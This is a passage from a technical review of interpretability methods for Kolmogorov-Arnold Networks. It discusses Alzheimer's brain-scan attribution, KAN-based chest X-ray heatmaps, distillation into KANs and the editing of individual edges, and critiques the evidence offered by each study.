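Murthy et al. (2026), in *Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging*, use path attribution to study Alzheimer's disease. They trained KANs on 7,428 brain scans from three public datasets, and the networks classified between 82% and 93% of the test scans correctly. The method scores each edge function, passes the scores through the network and produces a map of the brain. This map describes the network's behaviour across the whole population, whereas most attribution methods explain one scan at a time. Producing the map requires no further analysis of the training data, and the computation grows only linearly with the network's depth.

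Murthy et al. use the edge functions but reduce each one to a score. As with other attribution methods, a doctor sees a map of which regions influence the network's output, not a curve showing how the output changes with the input. The maps highlight regions that earlier research had linked to the disease, including parts of the corpus callosum and the temporal lobe. This makes the maps plausible but does not prove that they describe the network correctly. Tests that delete or restore the highlighted regions and record the network's response provide better evidence, and on these tests Murthy et al. report results competitive with or better than those of other methods.

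### Heatmaps for chest X-rays

In *KANEx*, Shailya, Ravi and colleagues (2026) say that they use the transparency of KANs to explain diagnoses from chest X-rays. They took pretrained image models, froze them and replaced only the final classifier with a small KAN. The frozen part turns each region of the X-ray into a list of numbers. They feed the numbers for one region at a time into the classifier and record the disease scores to make a heatmap, which they call a KAN-Map.

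This procedure does not involve inspecting individual edge functions. It runs the classifier on part of the image, which works just as well if the classifier is an MLP. Shailya and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM, a standard method based on gradients. They scored faithfulness by measuring how the network's confidence responds when the highlighted regions are removed and restored. On one of the image models with a spline classifier, the score rose from 3.9 with Grad-CAM to 9.1 with their procedure. This is good evidence for running the classifier region by region, but they did not try the procedure on the models without KANs, so the results cannot show that KANs made the heatmaps better.

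The maps are inaccurate in absolute terms. Shailya and colleagues compared them with boxes drawn around the abnormalities, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered together. The best score was about 0.08, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the original models with Grad-CAM. Two boxes of equal size score 0.08 when they share about 15% of their area.

Image models of this type usually average the values from all regions before classifying them. With a linear classifier, the average of the regional scores is exactly the score for the whole image. A curved classifier also loses this useful property. For example, if it squares its input, two regions with values 1 and −1 average to 0 and contribute nothing to the diagnosis, yet each scores 1 on the heatmap.

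The written explanations depend even less directly on the edge functions. Shailya and colleagues give a separate text-generating model the heatmap and the diagnosis, but no information about the curves, and ask it to justify the diagnosis as a radiologist would. Its reports matched the reference reports better when it was given KAN-Maps than when it was given Grad-CAM heatmaps, but a convincing justification can accompany a wrong diagnosis. Shailya and colleagues plan to have clinicians evaluate the system.

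### Copying a trained network into a KAN

A KAN might instead serve as a readable copy of an existing network. *Efficient Graph Knowledge Distillation from GNNs to Kolmogorov--Arnold Networks* (2025) trains a KAN to imitate a graph network, for efficiency, as its title suggests. But training a KAN on another network's outputs does not reproduce the way that network calculates them. The original might compute a product directly while the copy computes it from squares. Reading the copy could therefore explain the original's behaviour only on inputs where the two agree, and would reveal nothing reliable about its internal steps. The exact conversion by Schoots and colleagues does preserve those steps, but its curves are just the original weights drawn as bent lines.

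### What separable parts make possible

The best argument for KANs at this scale is that a person can work with individual edges without understanding the whole network. Alves and Vicente argue that KAN edges are exact, separate functions that a person can prune or edit. Their MLP curves were only probes, valid while the other inputs stayed at zero. An edge function depends on a single number, so a plot shows its full behavior over the plotted range.

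If an edge's output stays between −0.02 and 0.03 over its whole input range, deleting the edge can change the next node by at most 0.03, even for sentences nobody has tested. A program can calculate such limits for all 884,736 edges, and could also flag every edge that changes suddenly or behaves oddly near the end of its grid. Engineers could use these checks to find faults or compress a model without knowing what any node means.

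KANs and MLPs differ less in how they can be edited than some defenders of KANs suggest. An MLP's connections are also separable, although Mysore writes that MLPs have no individually editable functional units. Each connection multiplies a node's output by a weight, and anyone can change or delete that weight and calculate the exact effect on the next node. A KAN gives each connection its own curve, which allows finer edits, such as changing an edge's response to large values but not to small ones.

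An edit's effect on the next node is easy to predict, but its effect on the output may not be. In the KAN that multiplies x and y, deleting the edge that carries x² changes the output from xy to xy + x²/2. For x = 3 and y = 2, the output rises from 6 to 10.5. A reader can work this out in advance because the network has only six edges. In a language model, the altered node affects every later block, so the only practical way to learn the result is to run the model.

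Researchers could still test a claim about what a group of edges does in such a model. For example, if the group makes verbs agree with plural nouns, deleting it should make the model fail on pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" while leaving its other grammar intact. Alves and Vicente already have suitable models and thousands of such sentence pairs, but they measured only the overall loss in their interventions.
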